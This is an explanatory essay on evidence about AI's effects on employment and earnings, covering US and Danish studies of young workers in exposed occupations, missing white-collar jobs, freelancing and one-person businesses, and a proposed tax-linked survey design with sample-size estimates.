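Comparing whole occupations can detect losses that users and non-users share. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that earnings rose in the more exposed US occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment.

Newer data from Anthropic, Microsoft and the payments company Ramp show where people use AI, rather than what it could do. Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), an investment firm's white paper that draws on these data, estimates that AI has affected 5.8 million workers so far and predicts that the number will grow substantially. How people use AI may also matter. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* reports that pay is higher in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to assist their work and lower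 where they use it to automate tasks. But this comparison of pay levels doesn't show that using Claude changed pay, because lawyers earned more than data-entry clerks long before it existed.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls studies that rank occupations by exposure to AI inconclusive and argues for better data. Such studies can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes that affected the same occupations, such as higher interest rates, which hit technology firms especially hard.

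Payroll records suggest that employers have adjusted hiring more than wages. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from the payroll company ADP. According to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by around 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations rose, and wages changed little with exposure.

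### Missing white-collar jobs

Economists at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracked how the mix of US occupations changed after ChatGPT's release and how long people from jobs exposed to AI stayed unemployed. According to Fortune (2026), they concluded that the picture "largely reflects stability, not major disruption". Another of their analyses, covered in Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. Both analyses concern jobs, so they can't show whether AI users earn more.

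Such totals can hide losses in particular occupations. Employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). These occupations have about 10 million jobs, roughly 100,000 fewer than if they had grown as fast as total employment. Customer service representatives had some of the heaviest losses, while the number of medical secretaries and assistants grew fast.

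A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US gives a much larger number. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers say the gap comes mostly from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs. RAISE US funds retraining, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

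The gap of 1.5 million jobs depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment growth without AI would have been 0.2 percentage points a year lower than assumed after 2019, the gap would shrink by nearly a third. The fall of about 700,000 jobs since April 2023 doesn't depend on a trend, but AI may not be the cause. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

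Danish records offer a more direct test because they identify which workplaces encouraged AI. The share of workers aged 22 to 25 in the 11 exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard found no larger fall at workplaces that encouraged AI, and calculated that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the decline. Firms that stopped hiring because they expected to use AI later could still have contributed to it. The test also ends in 2024, before AI agents could do much of a junior programmer's work.

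### Are people without jobs turning to freelancing?

Someone who can't get a first job in marketing might freelance, stay in education or work in a café. The report on missing jobs doesn't follow these people, so it can't show how many chose each.

Freelancing looks like a poor alternative for many graduates, because entry-level work has become scarcer there too. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Entry-level postings on Upwork also fell, and faster than other postings. A graduate who turns to freelancing would often face the same shortage, without an employer to provide training.

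A household survey could easily miss even a substantial shift into independent contracting. If one in ten of the 1.5 million missing workers had become independent contractors, they would number 150,000, about 1% of the 11.9 million that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in 2023. To detect such a shift, researchers would need to follow individuals from failed job applications, or from college, into their later tax returns.

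### New one-person businesses

US business statistics can show whether more people are starting out alone, but not why. The Census Bureau's Nonemployer Statistics, which come mainly from tax records, count businesses without paid employees and total their receipts. Its Business Formation Statistics count applications for an employer identification number, the tax number a company needs before it can hire. Many sole traders never apply for one, so that series misses many freelancers.

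A rise in either series could mean that AI had made it easier to start a business, or that people had failed to find jobs. Average receipts are ambiguous too. Suppose 100 one-person design businesses take in $40,000 a year each, and AI then helps 50 beginners start businesses that take in $5,000 each. The average drops to about $28,000, although the original businesses take in as much as before. Receipts also aren't income, because the owner still pays for software, equipment and advertising.

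Neither series records AI use. The Census Bureau's business survey does, but it excludes businesses without employees. The Danish study has data on both AI use and earnings, but only for employees. Linking the two for independent workers would take a similar study that samples them and uses records of their earnings.

Researchers could draw a random sample of people who declared self-employment income before ChatGPT's release, including those who have since stopped. They would survey these people about what they sell, when they began to use AI, how often they use it and what they pay for it. With permission to link the answers to tax returns, the researchers could compare changes in profit between users and non-users in the same trade. Tax returns also include wages, so a copywriter who left freelancing for a salaried job wouldn't appear to have lost all their income. To study newcomers,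 the researchers would need a second sample of people who started later.

Tax returns don't record hours, so the survey would have to ask about them. Otherwise, a translator who used AI to earn the same profit in four days instead of five would seem to have gained nothing. Tax returns also omit undeclared income, which matters most for informal work and small side jobs.

The sample would have to be large. Among Danish employees, changes in earnings varied with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, even after adjusting for age, occupation and similar differences. With that much variation, a study would need about 1,600 users and 1,600 non-users for an 80% chance of detecting a 3% effect on income. If self-employed people's incomes varied twice as much, it would need about 6,300 of each. If the effect on their incomes were also only half as large, it would need four times that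 many.
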